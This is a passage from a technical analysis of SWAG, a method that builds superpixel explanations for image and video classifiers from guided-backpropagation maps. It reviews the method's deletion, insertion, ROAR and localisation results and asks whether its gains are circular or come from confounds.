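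This agrees closely with the search on photographs, even though the network, data and criterion were different. However, the researchers capped the colour weight at 20 in both searches, for the same reason, which partly explains the agreement on $w_c$.

They chose the number of segments after the weights. Deletion improved as they added segments, while insertion was best with very few and got steadily worse. The sum fell quickly at first and then levelled off, with its lowest point at 120. The curve is nearly flat there, so the evidence against very low numbers is much stronger than the evidence for 120 over, say, 150.

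Hartley and colleagues explain that precise explanations do better on deletion and cohesive ones on insertion, much as sharp and spread-out attribution maps do.

An attribution map can give low scores to pixels that the classifier's output depends on. As a simplified example, suppose a picture of a swan has 1,000 pixels, of which the head takes up 100, including 20 for the bill. The classifier gives "black swan" a probability of 1 when the whole head is visible and 0 otherwise. The attribution map is high on the bill but close to zero on the rest of the head, which therefore ranks below many background pixels.

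With fine segments, deletion removes the bill first and the probability collapses after 20 pixels, giving a score of 0.02. Insertion also restores the bill first, but the face may not be complete until 600 pixels are back, giving a score of 0.40. With one segment around the whole head, deletion has no effect until 100 pixels are removed and scores 0.10, while insertion restores the probability after the same 100 pixels and scores 0.90.

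| Segments | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and face separate | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Whole head in one | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Real classifiers respond more gradually, but in the same direction. The starting image probably adds to the effect, because SWAG-V's insertion test begins with a clip of all-zero pixels. Starting from a blurred image, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' version, might penalise small segments less.

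Adding the two scores also creates a weighting problem. The formula gives equal weight to a change of 0.01 in deletion and a change of 0.01 in insertion, but insertion usually varies more, so it has more influence on the total. When Hartley and colleagues compared five attribution maps on video, the deletion scores ranged from 0.113 to 0.194 and the insertion scores from 0.185 to 0.371, a range more than twice as wide.

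Noisy segments lower the insertion score, but they can still score well on deletion if they isolate important pixels, even when their outlines are ragged, as in the gradient-only version.

### Choosing the attribution map

Besides guided backpropagation, Hartley and colleagues tested two other cheap maps, the ordinary gradient and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. They compared these with random noise and with Sobel edges, a simple edge detector that makes no use of the network. The photograph scores come from Hartley and the video scores from Hartley and colleagues:

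| Map used to score segments | VGG16, deletion | ResNet50, deletion | Video, deletion | Video, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.192 |
| Sobel edges | 0.154 | 0.188 | 0.162 | 0.298 |
| Gradient | 0.134 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.302 |
| Gradient × input | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.371 |

Guided backpropagation has the best score in every column. The ordinary gradient does surprisingly badly. Sobel edges match it on ResNet50 and clearly beat it on deletion for video.

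On photographs, however, the comparison used ordinary SLIC segments, so it tested which map is best for scoring segments, not for drawing them. A good scoring map gives the right segments the highest scores, while drawing works best with a map that is fairly even across each important part and changes at its edge. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, which Hartley attributes to the strong influence of the network's activations on the backward pass. Such a map may produce narrow segments along the outline of a head instead of one segment that contains the head. It also often changes where the colour does, so the colour and attribution terms partly count the same edge twice. An obvious experiment would be to use one map to draw the segments and another to score them.

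### Evidence against a class

SWAG takes the largest absolute value at each pixel, which removes the sign before clustering begins. Hartley and colleagues do not examine how this affects the segments, but the formula implies that evidence for and against a class may end up in one segment with a high region score. Suppose a dog and a cat lie side by side, and the cat lowers the score for "dog". If the class score is equally sensitive to both animals, pixels on either side of the border can have the same $g$, which makes $d_g$ zero between them.

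Keeping the sign of the gradient would not solve this. A negative derivative means darkening the pixel would raise the score, which can easily be true of the dog's black nose. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a more useful sign, since for a linear model the result is the pixel's contribution to the score, but Hartley took absolute values of that map too.

Guided backpropagation partly reduces the problem because it discards negative signals, which removes much of the evidence against the class. But the user still cannot see that the cat counts against "dog". LIME can show this because its coefficients can be negative.

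### Segments for one class only

An attribution map is computed for a single class, so importance-aware segments are specific to that class too. This also follows from the method, though Hartley and colleagues did not test it. If a user asks why the network chose "dog" and then how much it supported "cat", SWAG I+G computes a second map and may draw different boundaries. The user cannot compare a segment's scores for the two classes, because the same segment may not exist in both explanations. With basic SWAG the comparison is easy, since the segments stay fixed and only their scores change.

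Building the segments from the average of the two maps weakens boundaries that matter to only one class. Cutting the image wherever either partition has a boundary produces smaller pieces, and each additional class would break the image up further.

Changing the class may alter the segments less than one would expect. Hartley repeated the deletion test on basic SWAG with guided-backpropagation maps for randomly chosen classes, and the score rose only from 0.092 to 0.104 on VGG16 and from 0.119 to 0.131 on ResNet50. Maps for the wrong classes kept about 85% of the improvement over random noise and did better than ordinary gradient maps for the right class. Hartley's explanation is that areas which activated the network score highly regardless of the class.

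If the maps are this similar, the segments for "dog" and "cat" may be similar too, which makes comparison easier. But this similarity also weakens the case for importance-aware segments. Boundaries that barely depend on the class show where the network responds strongly, but do little to explain why it chose one class over another.

### Networks without ReLUs

Guided backpropagation's rule is defined for ReLUs, but many transformers use other activation functions. Hartley and colleagues' experiments don't cover them, so this analysis is based on the rule alone. GELU, a common alternative, is a smooth function that multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Unlike a ReLU, it does not block all negative inputs. At $x = -1$ its slope is about −0.083, so a backward signal of −3 becomes +0.25.

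With a ReLU, guided backpropagation gives the same result whether it requires both $x$ and $R$ to be positive or computes the ordinary gradient and then discards negative results. With GELU, the results differ. In this example, the first version blocks the signal, while the second passes on 0.25. Anyone applying the method to a GELU network has to choose between them, and the original definition supports neither. Transformers also move information between parts of the image through attention layers, which the ReLU rule does not cover.

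The clustering can use any map with one value per pixel, so SWAG could use another attribution method. But the weights would probably need retuning, because $w_g = 8$ suits the sparse, edge-heavy maps of guided backpropagation. A smoother map would have more pixels in the middle of the 0–100 range, so the same weight would change how much attribution influences the boundaries.

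## Test results for superpixels that use gradients

In 2021, Hartley and colleagues published their tests of the three SWAG versions on two convolutional networks, VGG16 (2014) and ResNet50 (2015). Besides ImageNet, they used three fine-grained collections, in which the classes look much alike: CUB200 (200 kinds of bird), Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers 102. They trained both networks further on each of these three, and the networks then classified between 80 and 95% of the validation images correctly.

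SWAG was compared with other region methods and with two baselines that don't use the network. One baseline ranks pixels by how close they are to the centre of the image, and the other by how close they are to a randomly chosen pixel.

### Deletion on photographs

These are the deletion scores on ImageNet, averaged over the validation set, where lower is better:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
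| Closeness to a random pixel | 0.274 | 0.303 |
| Closeness to the centre | 0.153 | 0.177 |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.124 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| SWAG | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG I+G | 0.084 | 0.109 |
| SWAG G | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel | 0.051 | 0.074 |

Adding attribution to the clustering improves the score by lowering it 8 to 9%, and removing colour as well brings the total reduction to about 20%. All three versions score their segments with the same map, so the improvement must come from the segment boundaries. On VGG16, the drop from 0.092 to 0.073 is equivalent to the class keeping its full probability for about 950 fewer of the image's 50,176 pixels. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The pixel-level map still scores better than every region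 method, but SWAG G closes about half the gap between it and basic SWAG.

The fine-grained collections give the same order:

| Method | CUB200, VGG16 | CUB200, ResNet50 | Dogs, VGG16 | Dogs, ResNet50 | Flowers, VGG16 | Flowers, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the centre | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| LIME | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.107 | 0.214 | 0.218 |
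| XRAI | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| SWAG | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.206 | 0.168 |
| SWAG I+G | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 0.195 | 0.151 |
| SWAG G | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.177 | 0.137 |
| Guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.122 | 0.086 |

In these tests, SWAG G improves on basic SWAG by 7 to 18%, and SWAG I+G improves on it by 2 to 10%. On the bird photographs, I+G gains only 0.001 or 0.002. Hartley and colleagues tuned the weights of I+G on Stanford Dogs with ResNet50. The weights seem to work on other data too, since the gains on ImageNet and Flowers are larger than on that combination.

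The Flowers scores need careful interpretation because most of the photographs have the flower in the middle, so a method can do fairly well by highlighting that area. As Hartley points out, removing pixels from the centre outwards beats both Grad-CAM and RISE. It also comes within 0.007 of LIME.

Stanford Dogs with ResNet50 is the only combination on which another region method beats all three versions of SWAG. LIME scores 0.107, compared with 0.110 for SWAG G. Hartley and colleagues suggest that LIME's segments are about the right size for a dog's head, whereas SWAG tends to pick out the eyes and mouth. LIME makes about 37 segments per image, so the average segment has about 1,360 pixels, fewer than the 1,792 that the test removes in each step. If LIME ranks the head first, the test removes the whole head in its first step.

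However, segment size cannot be the whole explanation. LIME's segments don't depend on the network, so they are the same for VGG16, where LIME does worse than all three versions of SWAG. Perhaps ResNet50 depends more on the head as a whole, but none of the experiments test this. XRAI also does better than basic SWAG on this combination, and better than SWAG I+G by 0.001, which the published discussion does not mention.

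All these tests replace removed pixels with zero. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine replacement values and found that the choice heavily affects how attribution methods rank on deletion tests, for both a version of ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Nobody seems to have checked whether a different value would change the ranking of the SWAG versions.

### New segments for LIME

In SWAG, guided backpropagation both draws the segments and scores them. Hartley and colleagues separated these roles by giving their segments to LIME, which scores them without an attribution map. They requested 50 segments from SLIC, close to the number LIME normally makes, and measured deletion on ImageNet:

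| Segments given to LIME | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Shift (LIME's default) | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| SLIC, colour and position | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| SLIC with colour and attribution | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| SLIC with attribution only | 0.082 | 0.099 |

Replacing Quick Shift with ordinary SLIC makes the result very slightly worse. The improvement comes entirely from the attribution map, which lowers the score by 14 to 16% when combined with colour and by 21 to 23% without colour. This is the best evidence from the experiments on photographs that importance-aware boundaries are useful in themselves, because the map isn't used directly to score the regions.

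The gain from I+G is also larger than in SWAG. With fewer segments, each one is larger and more likely to mix important pixels with unimportant ones, so better boundaries can correct more. The scale for position, $w_s$, also rises from 12.9 pixels to 31.7 when the number of segments falls from 300 to 50. If the other weights stayed the same, attribution influenced the boundaries more than it does in SWAG.

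With attribution-only segments, LIME even beats basic SWAG, which starts from six times as many segments (0.082 against 0.092 on VGG16). Hartley sees this as a practical benefit, since adding segments to LIME normally requires many more runs of the classifier. But with these segments LIME needs the network's gradients, as SWAG does.

Hartley and colleagues do not report how many segments each version produced. SLIC can return fewer segments than requested, and the deletion score is sensitive to the number of segments, so unequal counts could explain some of the difference.

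### ROAR

ROAR retrains the network after removing the pixels ranked most important. Each explanation method required 30 trained networks per dataset. Because ROAR is so slow, Hartley and colleagues ran it only with ResNet50, on CUB200 and Stanford Dogs. They left out RISE and XRAI because computing those explanations for every image would have taken too long.

Hartley and colleagues summarise each method by the area under the curve of test accuracy, where lower is better:

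| Method | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the centre | 0.284 | 0.393 |
| Guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel | 0.231 | 0.435 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| LIME | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| SWAG G | 0.179 | 0.324 |
| SWAG | 0.173 | 0.320 |
| SWAG I+G | 0.172 | 0.319 |

SWAG G, the best of the three versions on deletion, is the worst on this test. SWAG I+G is the best, but it leads basic SWAG by only 0.001 on both collections, or about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The table doesn't give the spread across the five runs, and a difference this small could easily come from the random starting weights. On this evidence, importance-aware segments are no better than ordinary SLIC segments at finding what a retrained network could learn from.

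Hartley argues that SWAG G does worse because its segments spread past the outline of the object, so the test removes background while leaving parts of the object in place. On this account, I+G does best because it stays close to the outline while separating important parts inside it. This is plausible, and SWAG G at least does worse than basic SWAG on both collections (by 0.006 and 0.004). He also notes that I+G might do better with weights tuned for ROAR, but that tuning them would be impractical.

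The gap between SWAG and the pixel-level map is much larger than any gap between the three versions of SWAG. Guided backpropagation, which scores far better on deletion, does worse on Stanford Dogs than removing pixels from the centre outwards. Averaging the same map over segments lowers its score from 0.435 to 0.320. Some of this difference may come from the bias towards smooth masks that Song and colleagues found in ROAR, but that bias should affect the three versions about equally.

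### Object localisation

For the localisation test, Hartley and colleagues choose the part of an explanation to draw a box around in three ways. "Value" keeps pixels above a fixed fraction of the highest importance, and "mean" keeps those above a multiple of the average. "Energy" keeps the top-ranked pixels that together hold a chosen share of the total importance. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the box that a person drew is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. These are the percentages of errors on ImageNet:

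| Method | VGG16, value | VGG16, mean | VGG16, energy | ResNet50, value | ResNet50, mean | ResNet50, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 52.06 | 49.76 | 51.80 | 45.94 | 45.89 | 44.35 |
| Closeness to the centre | 47.57 | 48.18 | 47.68 | 47.57 | 48.18 | 47.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.28 | 46.32 | 49.63 | 56.44 | 51.53 | 52.35 |
| SWAG | 55.06 | 46.10 | 45.01 | 56.73 | 52.50 | 50.65 |
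| SWAG I+G | 54.57 | 46.44 | 44.95 | 56.33 | 52.10 | 50.70 |
| SWAG G | 54.16 | 45.95 | 44.86 | 56.69 | 52.07 | 52.02 |

The three versions differ by less than a percentage point in every column except the last, where the error of SWAG G is 1.37 points higher than that of basic SWAG. The threshold matters far more, as changing it moves the error of basic SWAG on VGG16 by ten points. On ResNet50, none of the versions does as well as a box based on the centre of the image.

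SWAG's errors mostly follow those of the guided-backpropagation map, so the map probably limits the result more than the segments do. Hartley and colleagues suggest that a different map might improve the result.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Hartley also used Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM), a dataset by Yang and Kim in which the important pixels are known in advance. Each image shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a pizza, pasted into one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bowling alley or a ski slope. One network learns to classify the objects and another the scenes. A good explanation should mark the object as important for the object network and unimportant for the scene network.

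For each network, the test scales every explanation to run from 0 to 1 and takes its average over the object's pixels. It then averages these values over all the images that the network classifies correctly, which gives $G(f_o)$ for the object network and $G(f_s)$ for the scene network. The model contrast score is the difference:

$$\text{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

Higher is better. The table sets Hartley's results for ResNet50 beside the ImageNet deletion scores for the same architecture:

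| Method | Model contrast score | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a later variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.326 | 0.147 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.312 | 0.142 |
| XRAI | 0.243 | 0.137 |
| LIME | 0.210 | 0.125 |
| RISE | 0.202 | 0.124 |
| SWAG | 0.194 | 0.119 |
| SWAG I+G | 0.200 | 0.109 |
| SWAG G | 0.194 | 0.095 |
| Guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel | 0.044 | 0.074 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Only basic SWAG is out of place, by 0.006. Hartley attributes this to the test, which gives higher scores to explanations that cover the whole object. Suppose the object network recognises a dog by its eyes, which take up 5% of the dog, and an explanation gives those pixels 1 and everything else 0. The explanation's average over the dog is 0.05, so its contrast score cannot exceed 0.05, however accurate it is. A vague explanation that averages 0.6 over the dog for the object network and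 0.3 for the scene network scores 0.30.

SWAG's explanations are precise. In one of Hartley and colleagues' bird examples, Grad-CAM highlights the whole bird, RISE highlights the head, and SWAG highlights areas within the head. The contrast score therefore measures coverage at least as much as faithfulness, and the scores of the three SWAG versions are too close to show that any of them is better.

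### Video

The image experiments include no insertion scores because Hartley ran ROAR instead. The 2022 SWAG-V paper reports both deletion and insertion scores. Hartley and colleagues used the middle 16 frames of each of 18,362 Kinetics 400 validation clips to explain two networks, C3D and R(2+1)D. They removed or restored 7,168 pixels at a time. The last two columns below combine the deletion and insertion scores into $J$, the criterion they had used for tuning. Higher is better for insertion, and lower is better for deletion and $J$.

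| Method | Deletion, C3D | Deletion, R(2+1)D | Insertion, C3D | Insertion, R(2+1)D | $J$, C3D | $J$, R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the centre | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.264 | 0.304 | 0.889 | 0.863 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.287 | 0.847 | 0.748 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.157 | 0.118 | 0.313 | 0.447 | 0.844 | 0.671 |
| EP-3D | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.233 | 0.266 | 0.849 | 0.808 |
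| SWAG, each frame separately | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.190 | 0.222 | 0.878 | 0.847 |
| SWAG-V | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.312 | 0.372 | 0.779 | 0.741 |
| SWAG-V I+G | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.314 | 0.381 | 0.773 | 0.730 |
| SWAG-V G | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.262 | 0.343 | 0.806 | 0.737 |

The gradient-only version is again the best of the three SWAG-V versions on deletion, but it is the worst on insertion for both networks. On C3D, its insertion score is slightly below the centre baseline's. SWAG G might also have looked much less impressive in the image experiments if they had included insertion.

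SWAG-V I+G improves on the appearance-only version in all four comparisons, so it improves deletion without worsening insertion. But the improvements are small, between 0.002 and 0.009. The largest is for insertion on R(2+1)D, the network on which the researchers had tuned the weights.

Hartley and colleagues call SWAG-V I+G the best-balanced method they tested. That holds for C3D, where it has the lowest $J$. But on R(2+1)D, Grad-CAM's $J$ is 0.059 lower, because its insertion score is much higher and its deletion score is only slightly worse.

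For localisation, the researchers used 10,704 clips from UCF101, another collection of human actions, part of which has a box around the action in every frame. An explanation had to overlap the boxes by more than half on average across the 16 frames. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over the same three kinds of threshold as for photographs:

| Method | C3D | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
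| Closeness to the centre | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.5 | 85.9 |
| SWAG, each frame separately | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| SWAG-V | 74.2 | 72.3 |
| SWAG-V I+G | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| SWAG-V G | 74.5 | 70.4 |

Letting segments extend through time reduces the error by 16 to 18 points compared with explaining each frame separately. Adding attribution to the boundaries changes the error by at most another two points. Even the best versions fail on about 70% of the clips.

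### Replications and vision transformers

A limited search of preprints found no independent replication of these results, either on the original networks or on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. The search did not trace citations, so it may have missed some work.

In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) run experiments on VGG16, two ResNets and a vision transformer. They compare their own segments with those of ordinary SLIC and the Felzenszwalb algorithm, and use XRAI as the existing region-based explanation. They discuss SWAG but do not include either of its importance-aware versions in the comparison.

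*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) is closer to basic SWAG. It groups ordinary gradient maps by appearance-only segments on ImageNet and reports better faithfulness scores, including deletion, than for the pixel-level maps. In SWAG, grouping worsens the deletion score from 0.051 to 0.092 on VGG16. The attribution maps may explain the difference, since SWAG's guided backpropagation is already very precise, while ordinary gradients are noisier and may gain more from averaging.

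*A Spitting Image* (2024) replaces the usual square patches in a transformer with superpixels and finds that this has a large effect on the resulting attributions. It does not use attributions to draw segments for an existing network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on convolutional networks and transformers. It sorts them into families based on gradients, class activation maps such as Grad-CAM, attention and perturbation, with no separate family for superpixels. It notes that each family relies on assumptions about the network's structure that newer transformers break. SWAG would share this problem because guided backpropagation assumes ReLUs.

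## What the deletion gains can and cannot show

The lower deletion scores of SWAG I+G and SWAG G fit Hartley and colleagues' hypothesis that segments drawn partly from an attribution map better match how a network uses features. They also fit the simpler hypothesis that averaging a map over segments drawn from the same map changes it less.

### The circularity argument

The simpler explanation can be set out in five steps:

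1. In SWAG I+G and SWAG G, the guided-backpropagation map helps to draw the segments.
2. The mean of the same map gives each segment its region score.
3. Segments drawn from a map tend to contain similar values of it, so the averaged map stays closer to the original than it would with colour segments.
4. The original map, with a separate score for every pixel, has a better deletion score than any region method in the tests.
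5. An averaged map that stays closer to the original will therefore probably score better on deletion than basic SWAG, even if the network treats none of the new segments as a unit.

"Circular" is slightly too strong a word for this. The deletion test runs the classifier, so a map's score depends on how the classifier's output changes as pixels are deleted. If guided backpropagation ranked pixels badly, staying close to its ranking would have made the scores worse. The gains show that the new segments lose less of a ranking that works well on this test. They don't show that the segments correspond to features the network uses, because a lower deletion score would be likely whether or not they did.

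### Variation between and within segments

An identity from statistics makes "closer to the original map" precise. With $\bar M$ for the mean of the whole map and $E_i$ for the mean over segment $R_i$, which is the region score in SWAG,

$$\sum_p \left(M(p)-\bar M\right)^2 = \sum_i |R_i|\left(E_i-\bar M\right)^2 + \sum_i \sum_{p \in R_i} \left(M(p)-E_i\right)^2$$

The left side is the total variation of the map. The first term on the right is the variation between segments, which remains after averaging. The second is the variation within segments, which averaging removes. This second term also equals the squared difference between the region map and the pixel map, summed over all pixels. Because the total is the same for every partition, a partition that keeps more variation between segments gives a region map closer to the pixel map.

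Six pixels in a row, with attributions 0, 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100, are enough to show the effect. Their mean is 50 and their total variation is 10,000. Suppose the strongest colour edge comes after the second pixel, while the map jumps from 20 to 80 after the third:

| Split | Segment means | Variation between | Variation within | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second pixel (colour edge) | 5 and 72.5 | 6,075 | 3,925 | 61% |
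| After the third pixel (jump in the map) | 10 and 90 | 9,600 | 400 | 96% |

SWAG's clustering pushes towards the second kind of split. K-means tries to make the sum of squared distances between pixels and their centres small. For SWAG I+G this sum is

$$\sum_p D'^2 = \frac{1}{w_c^2}\sum_p d_c^2 + \frac{1}{w_s^2}\sum_p d_s^2 + \frac{1}{w_g^2}\sum_p d_g^2$$

When each centre is the mean of its pixels, the last sum equals the within-segment variation of the rescaled map, so the algorithm is partly minimising the difference between the region map and the pixel map. SWAG I+G trades this off against both colour and position, while SWAG G trades it off only against position, so SWAG G should tend to stay closer to the pixel map. This may not hold in every case, because SLIC searches only near each centre and does not always find the best partition.

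A region map can also be closer to the pixel map and still do worse on deletion. Suppose the classifier depends only on the sixth pixel, which has attribution 100. Splitting after the fifth pixel gives segments with means of 40 and 100 and keeps 30% of the variation. The sixth pixel is then alone in the top segment, so removing one pixel destroys the prediction. The split that keeps 96% puts the sixth pixel in a segment of three, so the test has to remove all three. Deletion depends on the order of the segments, their sizes and the classifier's response, none of which appears in the identity. The identity makes lower deletion scores likely when the pixel map scores well, but does not guarantee them.

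### How much of the gap the new segments close

The pixel map's score gives a scale for the gains. On ImageNet with ResNet50, basic SWAG scores 0.119 and the pixel map 0.074, a gap of 0.045. The two importance-aware versions close this much of it:

$$\text{I+G: } \frac{0.119-0.109}{0.045} \approx 22\%, \qquad \text{G: } \frac{0.119-0.095}{0.045} \approx 53\%$$

With VGG16 the shares are 20% for SWAG I+G and 46% for SWAG G. On the bird, dog and flower photographs they are mostly smaller, from 7 to 21% for SWAG I+G and from 15 to 45% for SWAG G. The clustering formula suggests that SWAG G should have the larger share, since removing the colour term lets the segments follow the map more closely. Hartley and colleagues do not report how much of the map's variation each version keeps, so their results can't show whether these shares rise with the share of variation kept.

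The same calculation works for tests on which the pixel map does *worse* than basic SWAG. If a version of SWAG merely resembles the pixel map more, it should have the map's weaknesses as well as its strengths. The next table shows what share of the distance from basic SWAG to the pixel map each version covers, calculated from Hartley's results for photographs and video. A negative share means the version moved away from the pixel map.

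| Test | Pixel map compared with basic SWAG | SWAG I+G | SWAG G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ImageNet, VGG16 | better | 20% | 46% |
| Deletion, ImageNet, ResNet50 | better | 22% | 53% |
| Deletion, video, C3D | better | 7% | 38% |
| Deletion, video, R(2+1)D | better | 3% | 42% |
| Insertion, video, C3D | worse | −2% | 39% |
| Insertion, video, R(2+1)D | worse | −11% | 34% |
| ROAR, CUB200 | worse | −2% | 10% |
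| ROAR, Stanford Dogs | worse | −1% | 3% |
| Model contrast, ResNet50 | worse | −4% | 0% |

SWAG G behaves much as one would expect from the circularity argument. On C3D it covers 38% of the distance on deletion, where that helps, and 39% on insertion, where it hurts. Only the contrast score does not change. This pattern is weak evidence that segments drawn from the map alone explain the network better than colour segments do, because they reproduce the pixel map better and the pixel map scores well on deletion.

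SWAG I+G fits the argument less well. Its scores move towards those of the pixel map where that is an improvement and slightly away from them where it is not, so it gains a little on every test in the table. This is consistent with the combined boundaries being better. But the differences behind the negative shares are tiny, from 0.001 on ROAR to 0.009 on insertion, and the largest comes from the network on which the researchers tuned the weights, using a criterion that included insertion. The results are encouraging but too weak to show that the combined boundaries are better.

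### What the LIME result adds

The LIME results are the best evidence against the circularity argument. LIME's deletion score improved by more than a fifth when Hartley and colleagues gave it segments drawn from the attribution map alone. LIME scores segments by greying them out and running the classifier, without using the map. The identity, which depends on averaging the map, therefore does not apply, and the map can only have helped through the segment boundaries.

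Better boundaries could reduce the number of pixels the deletion test has to remove, which is the benefit the new segments were meant to bring. Suppose a network needs a patch of 200 pixels to recognise a swan. With 50 segments, the average segment on a 224 × 224 image has about 1,000 pixels. If a colour edge divides the patch between two segments of that size, the test has to remove 2,000 pixels to delete the whole patch. If the map puts the whole patch into one segment of 500 pixels, removing 500 is enough. LIME would rank that segment first because of how the classifier responded, whatever the segment's attribution.

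This reply is limited because LIME and the deletion test do nearly the same thing to the image. The test sets pixels to zero, which Hartley notes is the average colour of each channel after normalisation. In effect, the test greys out segments in order of how much the score fell when LIME greyed them out. The same is true of LIME with colour segments, so this overlap cannot by itself explain why the new segments do better. But if the network handles grey patches badly, some segments could look important in both procedures for that reason alone.

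Segments drawn from guided backpropagation may make the deletion test especially hard to interpret, because some of them may be narrow bands along the outline of an object. Greying out such a band removes evidence but also leaves an image unlike anything in the training data, and either change could lower the classifier's score. LIME would then give the band a high score, and the deletion test would give LIME a better result for it.

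Hartley and colleagues tested these versions of LIME only on deletion. Insertion from a blurred image and ROAR would both be useful further tests, though ROAR would require LIME explanations for every training image. The LIME result shows that averaging a map over its own segments does not explain the whole gain. It does not show whether the boundaries suit the network or only suit tests that grey out parts of the image.

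### Choices that favour deletion

Hartley and colleagues also used deletion scores when designing the method, to choose the weights of SWAG I+G and the rule for pooling attributions, and Hartley used them in choosing SLIC and guided backpropagation. Comparisons with other methods may therefore favor SWAG, because Grad-CAM and XRAI had no similar tuning in these experiments. LIME ran with its usual segments, although the later experiment showed that different ones could improve its score by a fifth.

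Most of these choices apply equally to all three versions of SWAG, so they cannot explain the differences among them. The weights $w_c$ and $w_g$ can explain them, because they were fitted to the metric for SWAG I+G. The gains are larger on ImageNet than on the dog photographs used for tuning, so ordinary overfitting is not the main worry. But weights can be good for deletion on every set of photographs and still be poor for any other purpose.

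SWAG I+G adds attribution to basic SWAG's clustering, but it also halves the influence of colour by setting $w_c$ to 20. Hartley and colleagues mention no special setting for basic SWAG, which suggests that it kept SLIC's default of 10. On Stanford Dogs, weakening colour from one end of the search range to the other improved the score of SWAG I+G by about 0.01, with the attribution weight unchanged. Its whole advantage over basic SWAG there is 0.005. Without a score for basic SWAG at $w_c = 20$, nobody can say how much of this advantage comes from the attribution map. SWAG G, which has no colour term, also lacks a matching control. Segments drawn from position alone would show how much of its gain comes from ignoring colour.

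### Segment counts

The number of segments may also differ, and more segments mean lower deletion scores. Basic SWAG had 235 segments on average, but the published results don't include averages for the other two versions. If reducing the influence of colour makes segments more regular, fewer of the original 300 may disappear.

Hartley's figures allow a rough limit on this effect. Going from 235 to 328 segments lowered the deletion score of basic SWAG by 0.006 on both networks. The starting grid caps the number that SLIC can return, and in Hartley's measurements no image had more than 289 when he requested 300. Assume that SWAG I+G reached 289 on every image and that the score falls in a straight line between the two measured points. The extra 54 segments would then lower the score by about 0.0035:

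| Version and network | Gain over basic SWAG | Largest share due to segment count |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG I+G, VGG16 | 0.008 | 44% |
| SWAG I+G, ResNet50 | 0.010 | 35% |
| SWAG G, VGG16 | 0.019 | 18% |
| SWAG G, ResNet50 | 0.024 | 15% |

A difference in segment counts could therefore account for a good part of the gain from SWAG I+G but only a small part of the gain from SWAG G. It could also make SWAG G's gain look smaller than it is, because a noisy attribution map may break segments into fragments that SLIC then merges, leaving SWAG G with fewer segments than basic SWAG.

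Equal counts would not make the comparison entirely fair either. Two partitions can each have 235 segments while one uses small segments where the map is high and large ones elsewhere. The deletion score depends mainly on the segments that the test removes first, so the partition with small top-ranked segments has an advantage even though the average segment size is the same. The limit in the table does not account for this.

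### Does guided backpropagation reflect the trained model?

The arguments so far depend on the attribution map containing information about the network. Two papers from 2018 question this for guided backpropagation. Their criticism matters more for importance-aware segments than for ordinary ones, because the map determines their boundaries as well as their scores.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the attribution map with the original. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. The maps from ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation showed no change on any of the networks and datasets, however many layers the researchers randomised.

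In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its guided-backpropagation maps looked different from those of a network trained on the true labels, but on handwritten digits they still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations. The researchers also compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, and guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most.

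*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) remarks that guided-backpropagation maps look more appealing than ordinary gradient maps but are not better in any clear sense.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offer a mathematical reason. They start with a small convolutional network whose weights are all random. Each filter $w$ compares itself with a patch of the image $y$, and the ReLU passes the result on only if $w \cdot y$ is positive. The filters that pass all point roughly towards the patch. Their sideways components point in every direction and cancel, so on average

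$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w \cdot \mathbb{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\,\right] \;\propto\; \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

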